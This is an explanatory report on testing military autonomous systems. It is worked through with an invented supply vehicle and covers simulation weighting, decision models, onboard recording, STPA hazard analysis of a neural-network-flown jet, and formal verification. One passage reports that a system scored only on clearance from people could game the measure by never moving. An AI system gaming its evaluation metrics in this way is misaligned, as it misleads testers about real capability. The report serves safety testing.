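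Past comparisons give better grounds for a weight. Suppose earlier tests of similar vehicles show that live and simulated failure rates differ with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and that the simulation is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. If p is the failure rate and s is that standard deviation, a rough upper limit on the number of live runs that the whole simulation is worth is

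p(1 − p) / s².

For a failure rate of about 1%, this gives 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.01², or 99 live runs. Since 2,000 simulated runs also contain some random error, they are worth about 94 live runs, a weight of 0.047 each. With 4,000 simulated runs, the weight would fall to 0.024, because more runs reduce the random error but do not fix flaws in the simulation. Adding simulated runs without lowering the weight would make the team overconfident.

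If past simulations were consistently too optimistic, the team should correct the bias before weighting the runs. It can also weight conditions differently, such as 0.05 for bare gravel and zero for tall grass. The team should finalize the weights before the live tests.

### Several autonomous systems together

Emergent behaviour arises when systems or their parts interact, and none of them would produce it alone. Porter and colleagues stress that it may be useful or harmful, expected or unexpected. Suppose each supply vehicle gives way to oncoming traffic and passes all its tests when tested alone. When two of them meet at a narrow bridge, both wait, whereas two human drivers would use a wave to settle who goes first. Two more vehicles queue behind them, and all four call the supervisor.

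Testing every pair of systems isn't enough, because one system's reaction to another can affect a third. With 20 types of system there are 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million possible combinations. Porter and colleagues propose drawing the systems as a network and labelling each connection with how likely the two systems are to interact, how much the interaction matters to the mission, and how inflexibly they respond. Testers would begin with the combinations that score high on all three. The labels would be based on expert judgement at first, and statistical methods for such networks are still at an early stage.

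Testers would then search these combinations in low-resolution simulation. The supply vehicle's team could keep the real decision software but show the surroundings as a map with moving points. If 100,000 simulated journeys produce 300 jams at the bridge, the team can rerun those 300 in a detailed simulation and stage five of them with real vehicles. It should also run some randomly chosen journeys in the detailed simulation, because a simple map would miss problems such as dust from one vehicle blinding the next one's camera.

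To validate such simulations, Porter and colleagues recommend a regular joint exercise in which mature and fielded autonomous systems interact without planned test points. Testers would then check whether the simulations reproduce those interactions. Because so much varies at once in an exercise, testers could seldom identify the cause of odd behaviour there and would have to investigate it in more controlled tests. Systems already in service would keep taking part because a new system can change how they behave.

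The study also favours a central organisation for these tests. If 20 programmes each tested their own system against the other 19, they would run 380 pairings, twice as many as necessary. The services would also have to agree on who pays for repairs, since an Air Force system could disrupt an Army one even when both meet their own requirements.

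## Decisions that testers cannot see into: component tests, decision models and onboard recording

Simulations and live runs show what the supply vehicle does in the conditions the team has tried. To predict what it will do elsewhere, the team needs to know what drives its choices, which nobody can read directly from a learned component such as the obstacle detector. The team can get part of the answer by testing the component alone, building a simplified model of how the vehicle decides, and recording internal signals while it runs. (The vehicle's figures are again invented.)

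### Why opacity is a problem for testers

A computer-vision model can have hundreds of millions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and they generally have no plain meaning. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), this opacity and the models' sensitivity to small changes in input make it harder to generalise from particular tests. The department regards AI made of hand-written rules as ordinary software, though large programs can also be nearly impossible to analyse fully.

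Porter and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car trained on roads where the ground rises at the edge, at a kerb or a bank. The car may learn to detect the road's edge by the rise and pass every test, then drive off a cliff because the ground there falls away. It would decide the same way in both places, but the testers would have misunderstood how. This mistake is unlikely with a pressure-operated landmine, because testers know what sets it off and can predict without a test that it can't distinguish a soldier from a farmer.

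Failures are also hard to trace when testers cannot see how a system makes decisions. If the supply vehicle passes a metre from a person, the detector may have missed them (perception), the software may have registered them but kept the vehicle moving (choice), or the brakes may have responded late (execution). These failures look the same from the roadside but need different repairs.

Some failures cannot be fixed by repairing the component. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a radar that detects targets by their motion. If it misses fast vehicles, engineers should be able to fix it. For slow vehicles, a lower detection threshold finds more targets but raises more false alarms, so users have to choose a compromise. A stationary vehicle may be indistinguishable from its background, whatever the radar's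 design. Similarly, if the supply vehicle's detector missed a person completely hidden by grass, the team would gain nothing by sending it back for repair. The vehicle would need another sensor or a lower speed limit.

### Obtaining a decision model

Porter and colleagues propose that testers obtain a decision model, evaluate it, and then verify, validate and accredit it. The model can be a rule, an equation or a small program, and it only has to be accurate enough for its purpose.

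How testers obtain it depends on the system's design. If separate modules pass readable information to each other, testers can learn a lot from the **design documents**. In the supply vehicle, a detector reports where people are, a tracker predicts their paths, and a planner decides whether to stop. If the documents show that the planner receives no information about the road surface, the team can predict that the vehicle won't brake earlier on wet gravel.

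The documents don't explain what happens inside the detector, so the team has to build that part of the model from data. The team can change one feature of an image at a time, such as clothing or light, and record how the output changes. Salience mapping estimates how much each part of an image contributed to the result. Researchers have also tried to link image features to activity inside the network, but in 2020 Porter and colleagues described this as extremely labour-intensive, with mixed success.

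These methods need many realistic inputs, preferably from the system's own sensors. Recorded images can't show how the vehicle would act to get a better view, for example by creeping forward. A simulation can, but to validate it, the team needs to know which features matter to the detector, which is what the team is trying to find out. As before, the team can alternate simulated and live tests, this time correcting the decision model as well as the simulation.

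Most systems need a combination of documents and data. The team can feed artificial inputs to one module at a time, then connect the modules into longer chains, working from both ends. Testing the modules only separately is risky because errors can grow as they pass along the chain. If the detector's position estimates are wrong by up to half a metre, and the tracker compares two estimates made 0.1 seconds apart, a person standing still may seem to move at 10 metres per second.

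Proprietary restrictions can prevent testers from recording data as well as from seeing documents. Porter and colleagues report that the programmes that withheld information from testers also refused to let them install recording equipment. The supply vehicle's contract should therefore give the team the interface documents, records of the training data, and the right to record and keep internal signals. It should also let the team run the decision software on inputs the team supplies. A developer that won't hand over its code might still agree to provide a locked copy that accepts test images and returns the results.

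### Evaluating the model and trying to prove it wrong

In the initial evaluation, testers judge whether the system's way of deciding is likely to work. If the model shows that a car finds the edge of the road by its painted lines, an expert can tell without a test drive that the car will fail on gravel. When the answer is less obvious, testers can use a rough simulation or compare the model with one for a system that already works well.

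A plausible model may still describe the system wrongly. In verification, testers check whether the model's predictions match the system's behaviour. In validation, they repeat the check in realistic conditions. In accreditation, an official accepts the model for a stated use.

The team should write down each prediction before the run, and choose runs for which rival models predict different results. For instance, the detector might recognise people by their outline or by their movement. A run with a person standing still would help to settle this, because only the outline model predicts a detection. A run with a person walking in the open wouldn't, because both models predict one.

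Porter and colleagues want testers to look for unpredicted behaviour, good or bad. If the vehicle unexpectedly detects a person in thick fog, the team has misunderstood something, and its other predictions become less credible. Bad behaviour is easier to manage if it is predictable. For example, if the vehicle always halts at tall grass, commanders can choose another route. Before changing the model, the team should rule out a broken sensor, because a sensor fault isn't evidence of how the software decides.

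Porter and colleagues present the procedure as a roadmap and leave several techniques to later papers, so a team that adopts it has to work out some of the details.

### Testing the learned component alone

The team can score the detector on stored images long before it has a vehicle. The Department of Defense recommends three separate sets of data. The developer trains the model on the first and uses the second, called validation data, to adjust its settings. The third is for testing how well the model handles images not used in its development.

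A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces many near-copies of each scene. If the team splits the pictures at random between the training and test sets, the test set will contain people who appear in nearly identical training pictures, and the detector's score will be too high. The team should keep each drive, and preferably each location, within a single set.

An average error rate can also mislead. The table shows how many people the detector missed in 2,000 test images, each with one person in it.

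| Person in the image | Missed by day | Missed at night | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | 10 of 500 (2%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 110 of 1,000 (11%) |
| Villager | 32 of 800 (4%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 92 of 1,000 (9.2%) |

Overall, the detector seems to miss villagers less often than soldiers, but it misses villagers more often than soldiers both by day and at night. The totals are misleading because the detector misses people more often at night, and half of the soldiers' images come from night drives, compared with a fifth of the villagers'.

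The mix of cases also affects how much to trust an alarm. Porter and colleagues imagine testing a mine detector on 100 mined routes and 100 clear ones. It raises an alarm on 99 of the mined routes and 5 of the clear ones, so it classifies 97% of the routes correctly. But if only 1 route in 100 has mines, the detector would raise 99 true alarms and 495 false ones over 10,000 routes, so 17% of its alarms would be real.

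The supply vehicle's detector attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each report. The scores are calibrated if, for example, reports with a score of 0.9 are correct about 90% of the time. Scores can be perfectly calibrated on average but wrong in every condition. Out of 1,000 reports with a score of 0.9, 760 of the 800 made by day might be correct (95%), but only 140 of the 200 made at night (70%). The overall rate is exactly 90%, but a planner that relied on the score would overestimate the accuracy of night reports. The team could correct the night scores with a formula, but that wouldn't improve the detector's ability to detect people. Calibration also doesn't account for people the detector never reported, because they have no score.

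Poor results can come from the training data even when the algorithm is sound. Sparrow and colleagues describe a classifier that learns what a cat is from pictures of house cats and tigers, and then probably does badly on cougars. Rare cases are especially difficult because engineers often reuse the few examples they have. If they train a detector on the same 12 pictures of people lying in grass 100 times each, it may learn to recognise those pictures instead of people in grass. To find out whether more data would help, the developer could train the detector on a quarter, half and all of the available images and compare the miss rates. If the miss rate is still falling between half and all of the images, more images will probably help. If it has levelled off, the team should suspect the algorithm, the camera or a lack of variety in the images.

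### Measuring decisions that have no single right answer

Porter and colleagues distinguish decisions about what the situation is, what to do next and which goal to pursue. Testers can compare a vehicle's picture of its surroundings with a record of where everything was, and judge its steering and braking by whether they achieve the goal. Choices of goal are harder to judge because a mission's success or failure doesn't reliably show whether the choice was sensible.

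Measuring progress during the mission helps, much as American football statistics include yards gained as well as games won. For the supply vehicle, one such measure is whether it could still have stopped if a person had stepped into its path. Suppose it passes a person with 2 metres to spare, once at 10 metres per second and once at 5. Including the camera's delay, it needs 23 metres to stop at the higher speed and about 6.5 at the lower. If the person had stepped out 15 metres ahead, the vehicle could have stopped in time only at the lower speed. Both passes have the same clearance and no collision, but the slower one was the better decision.

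Expert judgement can cover choices that are harder to measure. Military instructors often assess a student's tactics by asking the student to explain them. If the vehicle halted at a doubtful bridge, the team could give five experienced drivers the information the vehicle had and ask which choices they would accept. The drivers shouldn't know what the vehicle did or what happened afterwards. If four accept a halt, three accept a detour and none would cross, the team can count both the halt and the detour as acceptable. If the drivers disagree more widely, the team should report the disagreement.

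Tests for human drivers are a useful starting point, but they leave a lot out because examiners can assume that a sixteen-year-old who passes a short eye test sees the world much as other people do and wants to stay alive. The team testing an autonomous vehicle has to test for the equivalent abilities.

Developers may also optimise a system for whatever testers measure. A vehicle scored only on its clearance from people would score best by never moving. Porter and colleagues therefore recommend using several measures for each part of the task, and telling the developer what the mission requires while keeping the exact measures secret.

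### What to record on board

Cognitive instrumentation records the signals inside a system that lead to its decisions. Human observers can't see these signals, so they may describe two situations as identical when the software processes them differently. The supply vehicle's team might record the following.

| Signal | What it helps to distinguish |
|---|---|
| Camera images and the camera's condition | A faulty camera from a detector that misses a visible person |
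| The detector's reports, with positions and confidence scores | Flawed perception from a later error |
| The predicted paths of people and vehicles | A person the software missed from one whose movement it misjudged |
| The options the planner considered, with their scores | A bad choice from a reasonable choice based on wrong information |
| Commands to the brakes and steering, and their response | A wrong decision from a correct one carried out badly |
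| Times and software versions | A wrong answer from a late one, and an old fault from a new one |

The team compares these signals with an independent record, such as the positions of the dummies, to find the earliest error. Even if every signal is accurate, the vehicle may lack information it needs. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that would brake better on ice if it had temperature data. Better software may not solve that problem if the vehicle has no temperature sensor.

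The connections between modules are the easiest places to record data. Within a neural network, it is often unclear which signals matter. If the vehicle used a single network to turn images directly into steering commands, the team would have little to record between the input and the output.

Recording everything would take a lot of storage. Uncompressed colour video at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and ten frames a second takes up about 1.8 terabytes in an eight-hour day, while the detector's reports and the planner's options might need only 0.6 gigabytes. The team could record the reports and options continuously and hold the video in temporary memory, saving only the 30 seconds before and 10 seconds after each hard stop or supervisor intervention. Video of twenty such events a day would take up about 50 gigabytes.

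This scheme would miss some of the worst failures. If the detector misses a person and the vehicle drives past, nothing unusual happens on board, so the recorder saves no video. The team should therefore also save some clips at random. Porter and colleagues expect testers to record more at first and cut back once they know which signals matter, but they want the equipment to remain adjustable for later updates and accident investigations.

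Recording equipment also takes up space, adds weight and uses power. If recording slows each decision by 0.05 seconds, the vehicle travels half a metre further at top speed before it reacts. The team should measure this delay and run its final tests with the recording settings the vehicles will use in service. The team must also protect the recordings, because an enemy could use them to work out how the vehicle decides, or alter them to corrupt its later training.

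### What a 94% match can predict

Suppose the team builds a decision model that uses the vehicle's speed, the distance to a person and how much of the person is visible to predict whether the vehicle will stop for them. The team checks the model against 500 cases that weren't used to build it. The model agrees with the vehicle in 470 of them (94%), but 24 of the 30 disagreements occur at night. To tell whether the model agrees less often at night, the team needs to know how many of the 500 cases were at night.

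| | Day | Night | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Model agrees with vehicle | 394 (98.5%) | 76 (76%) | 470 (94%) |
| 95% confidence interval for agreement | 97–99% | 66–84% | 92–96% |
| Vehicle stopped | 345 (86%) | 75 (75%) | 420 (84%) |

Always predicting a stop would be right in 86% of the day cases and 75% of the night cases. The model does much better by day, but at night it is right in only one more case out of 100. The 94% agreement applies only to this mix of day and night cases. For vehicles that travelled only at night, the expected agreement would be 76%.

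The team can use the model to predict most daytime stops in conditions similar to the 400 day cases. If those cases include speeds of 5 and 10 metres per second, for example, it can reasonably predict what happens at 7. It can also use the model to find daytime encounters where a stop looks doubtful, then test those live. It shouldn't rely on the model at night, in snow if none of the cases included snow, or after the developer has changed the detector.

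Even by day, the model is wrong in about 15 of every 1,000 encounters, so testers can't use it to show that the vehicle comes too close in fewer than 1 in 1,000. Agreement between the model and the vehicle also doesn't show that the vehicle is safe. If the model predicts that the vehicle will drive on towards a person lying in grass, and the vehicle does so, that counts as one of the 470 agreements.

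The onboard recordings can help explain the disagreements. Suppose that in 20 of the 24 night cases, the model predicted a stop but the vehicle drove on, and that in 18 of those the detector never reported the person. The model was probably right about the planner but wrong about what the detector can pick up in the dark. The team might add the contrast between the person and the background to the model, and would then need new night cases to check the change. With 100 new cases, the model would have to agree with the vehicle in at least 96 to show, at 95% confidence, that its agreement at night is above 90%. The improved model would only predict when the detector misses people, so the developer would still have to fix the detector.

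### Whether explanations help people predict behaviour

Some tools explain individual decisions, for example with a heat map showing which parts of an image most influenced the detector. An explanation can look convincing without helping anyone predict what the system will do next.

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidance says testers may still need explanation tools where recordings don't make an AI component understandable, but it offers little evidence that these tools help people predict what the component will do. Its account of cognitive instrumentation includes no measurements of that effect. The guidance acknowledges a lack of resources on the method and refers testers to a 2019 paper on explainable AI. Porter and colleagues cite an older, modestly encouraging result, in which researchers examined game-playing software and found strategies that obviously wouldn't work outside its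 training. Finding such strategies helps experts reject a bad design, but it doesn't show that explanations help people predict individual decisions.

The supply vehicle's team could test whether heat maps help people predict the vehicle's decisions. It could show 40 people the same examples of those decisions, giving half the people heat maps as well, and then ask everyone to predict whether the vehicle will stop in 30 new encounters. If the group with heat maps is right 80% of the time and the other group 78%, the heat maps add little. The team should separately score the encounters in which the vehicle fails, because people can predict most ordinary stops by assuming that the vehicle behaves sensibly.

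The team can also test whether an explanation is accurate. If a heat map suggests that the detector recognised a person mainly by their legs, the team can hide the legs behind a low wall and run the detector again. If the confidence score hardly changes, the explanation was probably wrong.

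## Finding hazards before testing: control analysis and failure-path tests

Recordings and decision models help the supply vehicle's team explain what the vehicle has already done. Before live driving starts, the team also has to look for dangers that nobody has seen yet. A hazard is a system state that leads to harm if the surroundings are unfavourable, such as a moving vehicle within 2 metres of a person. (The vehicle's details and figures are again invented.)

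According to the Department of Defense, accidents with military equipment kill several people every year, even with highly trained operators. The department expects safety to be harder to achieve when people supervise a system remotely or after a delay, when developers use off-the-shelf software with little evidence of its safety, and when developers fix hazards only after something has gone wrong.

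Haugh and colleagues noted in 2018 that AI's most striking successes had come where mistakes had minor consequences, which is seldom the case in military systems. They also expected software to have major bugs when developmental tests began, and possibly still during operational tests.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Engineers have long used two methods to look for hazards. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the components, the ways each can fail and what each failure would do to the system. In fault tree analysis, they start from an unwanted event and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

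A fault tree can also give the probability of a failure. Suppose the supply vehicle's main brake fails in 1 of 10,000 stops and its emergency brake in 1 of 1,000. If the failures are independent, both brakes fail together in 1 of 10 million stops. But if both need power from the same battery, and the battery fails in 1 of 100,000 stops, the vehicle loses both brakes about 100 times as often.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a real case of such a dependency. The manufacturer of an aircraft battery had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The battery malfunction also cut off power to the aircraft's system for clearing smoke.

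Engineers can add a shared battery to a fault tree once they notice it. They have more trouble with accidents in which every part works as specified, because there is no failure to put in the tree. Leveson and Thomas describe a Navy pilot who aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile, as the test plan required. The designers had programmed the software to substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna was in front of the dummy, so the software launched a live missile instead.

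They also describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors in its legs gave false touchdown signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it in the software requirements. The software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) diagrams the lander's loss as a control loop. The computer received a false signal, so its record of the situation was wrong, and it gave a command that would have been correct if the lander had been on the ground. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way to look for such loops before they cause an accident.

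### Four steps for one order, "proceed"

When the supply vehicle can't determine whether the way ahead is clear, it halts and sends the supervisor a still image. If the supervisor sends "proceed", the planner ignores the object that caused the halt, and the vehicle moves off.

The team begins by listing the **losses** it wants to prevent, which are death or injury, a wrecked vehicle and an undelivered load. It then lists the **hazards** that could lead to them:

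- H1: The moving vehicle comes within 2 metres of a person.
- H2: The vehicle drives onto ground or a bridge that can't carry it.
- H3: The vehicle stands where it blocks the route or is exposed to attack.

Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to list no more than about seven to ten hazards and to leave component faults off the list. A fault such as "the detector fails" is one possible cause of H1, and starting from it would make the team more likely to overlook other causes.

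Next, the team draws the **control structure**, a diagram of who can give which orders and what information comes back. The supervisor can tell the planner to proceed, stop or take another route, and receives the vehicle's position, speed, image and reason for halting. The planner controls the motor and brakes, and receives the speed and the reports on people and obstacles. The supervisor and the planner each rely on a process model, a picture of the current situation that may be wrong. The diagram already shows a gap, because the supervisor cannot tell how old the image is.

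In the third step, the team looks for **unsafe control actions**. It considers four ways in which each order could lead to a hazard.

| How the order goes wrong | Supervisor's "proceed" to the planner | Planner's "proceed" to the motor |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The supervisor doesn't send it while the vehicle blocks the narrow bridge and the way is clear (H3) | The planner doesn't give it after the supervisor has cleared the way off the bridge (H3) |
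| Given when it shouldn't be | The supervisor sends it while a person is in the vehicle's path (H1) | The planner gives it while the ground ahead is too soft (H2) |
| Wrong time or order | The supervisor sends it before the vehicle in front has left the bridge, which can carry only one (H2) | The planner gives it after a more recent "stop", while a person is crossing (H1) |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The supervisor leaves it in force beyond the first patch of grass, and a person is lying in the next (H1) | The planner withdraws it when the vehicle is halfway across the bridge (H3) |

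The last row applies only if "proceed" is a lasting permission. If it is a single command to move off, the team would record the same dangers under "stop", as a command given too late or too early. Each entry has to describe the real situation, such as "while a person is in the vehicle's path". "Because the supervisor thought the path was clear" is a cause, which the team looks for in the fourth step.

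The team works backwards from each entry to find its **causes**. Suppose the supervisor sends "proceed" while a person is in the path. The image took 2 seconds to arrive, the supervisor took 12 seconds to answer because they were busy with another vehicle, and the order took 1 second to reach the vehicle. The planner is therefore acting on an image that is 15 seconds old. In that time, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second can cover 21 metres, enough to get from outside the image to the object that the vehicle halted for. The detector reports the person, but the planner discards the report because the supervisor has cleared that spot.

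Every component met its specification, and the supervisor answered within the 15 seconds the team allows, so an FMEA of the camera, data link and detector could easily miss this accident.

The same unsafe action can have other causes. The person may be sitting too close to the vehicle to appear on camera. The supervisor may have ordered "proceed" for tall grass 20 times that morning and expect grass again, or may be too overloaded to look carefully. The team also has to consider safe orders that the system carries out badly. For instance, the data link could drop out and deliver an old "proceed" a second time when it reconnects.

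### Turning causes into constraints and tests

The team can turn each unsafe action into a safety constraint by reversing it, for example, "The supervisor must not send 'proceed' while a person is in the vehicle's path." This constraint is correct, but a supervisor relying on an old image can't follow it. The team can derive more useful, testable constraints from the causes of the unsafe action.

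| Constraint | Test | The vehicle passes if |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle must reject a "proceed" based on an image more than 3 seconds old | Delay the data link by 0 to 10 seconds, in steps of 1 second | It stays put whenever the image is too old, and asks again |
| "Proceed" must cover only the object that the supervisor saw | Pull a dummy in front of the grass after the supervisor has answered | It stays put and reports the dummy |
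| The vehicle must not obey the same "proceed" twice | Cut the link after an order, reconnect it and send the order again | It ignores the repeated order |
| An order for one vehicle must not move another | Halt two vehicles and clear only one | Only the cleared vehicle moves |

The first constraint means the design must change from a still image to live video, because a still image would leave the supervisor no time to think. The second constraint is also necessary because a person can still walk about 4 metres in 3 seconds. However, a vehicle that keeps rejecting orders because of a strict time limit will spend longer on the bridge (H3), so the team should count rejected orders as well as dangerous movements.

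Engineers may be able to prove that the software obeys a constraint, or add an onboard monitor to enforce it. Hobbs (2022) used STPA to derive constraints for such a monitor on an uncrewed aircraft flown in formation by a neural network. The analysis included the ground station and the crewed lead aircraft.

### Choosing which failures to inject

In failure-path testing, testers deliberately create faults and observe how the system responds. The Department of Defense lists faults such as invalid inputs, slow or broken networks, memory shortages, and software processes that interfere with each other. Testers check whether the system reports and records the fault, then recovers or continues safely with reduced abilities. With a suitable test interface, they can alter sensor readings or introduce software faults without damaging the vehicle.

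The number of possible fault combinations grows quickly. If ten components can each stop producing output, respond late, freeze, give wrong values or work intermittently, there are 50 single faults and 1,125 pairs of faults in different components. At ten minutes a run, testing each pair once under one set of conditions would take almost 190 hours.

The STPA results help the team choose which failures to test and in which situations. A slow data link matters little on an empty road but a great deal when the vehicle has halted near people, so the team should introduce the delay in that second situation. The results also show which response is safe in each situation. An immediate stop protects a person on the track, but it could strand the vehicle on the bridge.

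A frozen camera image is worth testing because the software may not detect the fault. A blank image is easy to detect, but a repeated image of an empty road looks the same as a live one. At top speed, the detector's average range of 40 metres leaves the vehicle 15 metres, or 1.5 seconds, to spare. The team could freeze the image for 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 5 seconds as the vehicle approaches a dummy, first in simulation and then at low speed on a closed track. The software should start braking well before the freeze reaches 1.5 seconds, because it sometimes detects people later than average.

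An injected fault may differ from the real one. Blacking out half of the image in software is easy to repeat, but mud on the lens also blurs and scatters light, so the team should put real mud on the lens in a few runs. The department warns that some faults take time to show. A program that slowly uses up its memory could pass every ten-minute test and then crash after six hours.

The team should also inject some faults that the analysis didn't suggest, perhaps in one run out of five, because the analysts may have overlooked something. The team can automate the cheaper tests and repeat them after every software update.

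### A jet flown by a neural network

In July 2023, the US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron flew the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed jet, under the control of neural networks. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes the hazard analysis the team did before the flights. Developers had trained the networks by trial and reward in simulation, and a separate programme had developed the aircraft.

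The aircraft already had several safeguards. Its flight computer limited each command from the network and disconnected the network if the aircraft exceeded its speed or altitude limits. The network's own software could also disconnect the network, and the remote pilot could do so at any time. The aircraft had also been through the required airworthiness and safety reviews.

The analysts treated the network as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the safeguards would still work. This let them look for hazards without having to explain how the network made decisions. Their control structure included the remote pilot, the test conductor, the operator of the autonomy software and the pilot of a nearby crewed aircraft.

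They found that the limits on individual commands didn't prevent dangerous combinations. The limits also didn't depend on earlier commands, so the network could have rocked the aircraft back and forth with growing force. The supply vehicle could have a similar flaw if its top speed and its sharpest turn were each acceptable alone but would tip it over when combined.

The team couldn't easily change the automatic disconnection's speed and altitude limits, so they could test it only by flying the aircraft to the real limits. The remote pilot also had no direct sign of whether the network was flying the aircraft, because the "autonomy mode" indicator could be on when it wasn't. Confusion over who was in control could have been catastrophic, according to the paper's abstract in MIT AeroAstro's *"Safety implications of autonomous vehicles" wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*. Even the automatic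 manoeuvre meant to return control safely to the pilot created new risks.

The Department of Defense reports that the analysis found 50 more safety-critical issues and led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. The team could often change only the procedures because the design was already fixed. Bowers and Thomas call some of these fixes "band-aids" and recommend doing the analysis during design. A clear indicator would have helped the pilot on every flight without relying on people to remember a procedure.

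The work took three sessions of four, five and two days, including training. Bowers and Thomas recommend at least five days for a detailed analysis, with testers, operators and system specialists taking part.

### Comparing the methods

A presentation published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, separates unreliable systems from unsafe ones. It assigns failures that cause no danger to FMEA, dangerous failures to both the older methods and STPA, and dangers that arise without any failure to STPA alone. On this view, the supply vehicle's team would still use FMEA to find which worn parts would make the vehicle break down.

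Leveson and Thomas make the stronger claim that, in all of the many evaluations comparing STPA with older methods, STPA found every scenario the older methods did and many more. They also say it took much less time and money. But they teach and promote the method, and they support the claim by citing workshop presentations rather than giving counts of scenarios or hours.

They also argue that, in theory, STPA can find everything the older methods would, because it covers component failures as well as unsafe interactions. But in practice, a team might spend all its time on the supervisor's orders and overlook a leaking brake line, which the component list in an FMEA would have prompted it to consider.

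The 50 issues from the XQ-58A analysis are good evidence that the earlier reviews had missed a lot, but they don't allow a fair comparison with the older methods. The analysts could build on the earlier reviews, and no second team spent the same 11 days repeating the older methods. The count therefore doesn't show how many of the 50 issues another careful review would have found, or how many issues only the earlier reviews had caught.

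A fairer test would have several pairs of teams analyse the same vehicle, with the same documents and number of days. One team in each pair would use STPA, and the other would use FMEA and fault trees. Reviewers who didn't know which method had produced each scenario would then remove duplicates and judge which scenarios were credible.

### Deciding when the analysis is finished

STPA doesn't give probabilities. Analysts assume the worst case, so they keep an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard should prevent harm. They can rank the unsafe actions by how bad a loss each could cause, but they need fault trees, test data or expert judgement to estimate how likely each is.

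The quality of the results also depends heavily on the analysts. Wijayratne (2024) describes a flight-test team that had little trouble with losses, hazards and the control structure but struggled with unsafe actions and their causes. The team didn't know where to start, disagreed about how to categorize actions, lost interest because the work took so long, and couldn't tell when they had finished. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way of writing the causes, to help beginners who get stuck and to make gaps easier to see.

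Leveson and Thomas call the list of four kinds of unsafe action "provably complete", but the claim covers only the kinds. Analysts still have to think of the orders, situations and causes.

The supply vehicle's team can estimate roughly how many causes it has missed by splitting into two groups that search separately. Suppose one group finds 30 causes and the other finds 24, with 18 on both lists, which makes 36 different causes. The second group found 18 of the first group's 30 causes, or 60%. If its 24 causes are also 60% of all the causes, there are about 40 in total, and the team has missed about four.

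The real number is probably higher, because causes that are hard for one group to find tend to be hard for the other. Both groups also work from the same control structure. If that structure leaves out the mechanic who can move the vehicle with a hand-held control, neither group is likely to find the hazards the mechanic's orders could create.

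## Formal verification and runtime monitors

Hazard analysis gives the supply vehicle's team constraints with words like "never" in them, which tests alone can't establish. After 2,995 clean runs, the team can claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but the next run could still fail. Formal verification offers a mathematical proof, which covers every case in a model of the system, including cases nobody thought to test, but no case outside it. (The vehicle's details and figures are again invented.)

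The Department of Defense treats proofs as one source of evidence alongside tests. It warns that proofs need specialists and expensive tools, take a lot of computing for large systems, and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world. The team therefore has to limit proofs to small, critical parts of the vehicle.

### Model checking, theorem proving and neural networks

| Technique | Input | Output | What limits its size |
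|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | A finite model and a property | Confirmation for every reachable state, or the steps that lead to a violation | The number of states multiplies with each added part |
| Theorem proving | Definitions, assumptions and a claim | A proof that software has checked | The time of skilled people |
| Neural-network verification | A trained network, a range of inputs and a condition on the output | A proof for the whole range, an input that breaks the condition, or no answer in the time allowed | The size of the network and the width of the range |

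In **model checking**, a program explores every state the model can reach. Suppose the model of the vehicle's stop logic has 6 driving modes, 11 speeds, 4 brake settings, a stop command that is on or off, and a data link that is up or down. That makes 1,056 states, which a computer can check almost instantly. The team enters a claim from its test plan: "The vehicle never moves while a stop command is active."

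The program finds a violation in one step. The vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second when the supervisor sends "stop", so it is moving while a stop command is active. The stop logic is fine, but the claim requires the vehicle to stop instantly. The team rewrites the claim to say that the vehicle must be stationary within 3 seconds of receiving the command and stay stationary until the supervisor releases it.

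The number of states grows quickly as vehicles are added. Four such vehicles have 1,056⁴, or about 1.2 trillion, combined states. Model checkers can skip many equivalent states, but a team usually has to simplify a large system before checking it, and the check will miss any fault in the details the team leaves out.

In **theorem proving**, people build a proof with software that checks each step. They can reason about every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second instead of 11 chosen values. But if they fail to find a proof, they may not know whether the claim is false or they have missed an argument. Proofs on paper can also cover continuous motion. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) uses a paper proof for a model of an aircraft with two commands and eight changing quantities, such as altitude and roll angle.

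**Neural-network verification** tools usually calculate limits on what a network can output. Suppose a tiny network's score for "person" is 0.6 + a − b, where a and b both equal the same change in brightness, from 0 to 0.2, and a tool has to prove that the score is always at least 0.5. The true score is always 0.6, because a and b cancel. But a tool that tracks a and b separately must allow for a = 0 and b = 0.2, which would give 0.4, so it can't complete the proof. If it splits the range at 0.1 and checks each half, the lowest score it has to allow for is 0.5, and the proof succeeds.

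If a network had 20 inputs and the tool had to split each input's range in two, it would have over a million pieces to check. A colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has 6.2 million input values. Tools have more efficient ways to split the problem, but proofs about images generally cover small changes to one picture. The team might prove that the obstacle detector will still detect a particular soldier if each pixel's brightness changes by up to 2%, but the proof wouldn't cover the same soldier lying down.

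An annual competition compares these tools. The organisers run every tool themselves, on standard hardware. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The 2026 round again compared the tools' speed and how well they handle larger problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

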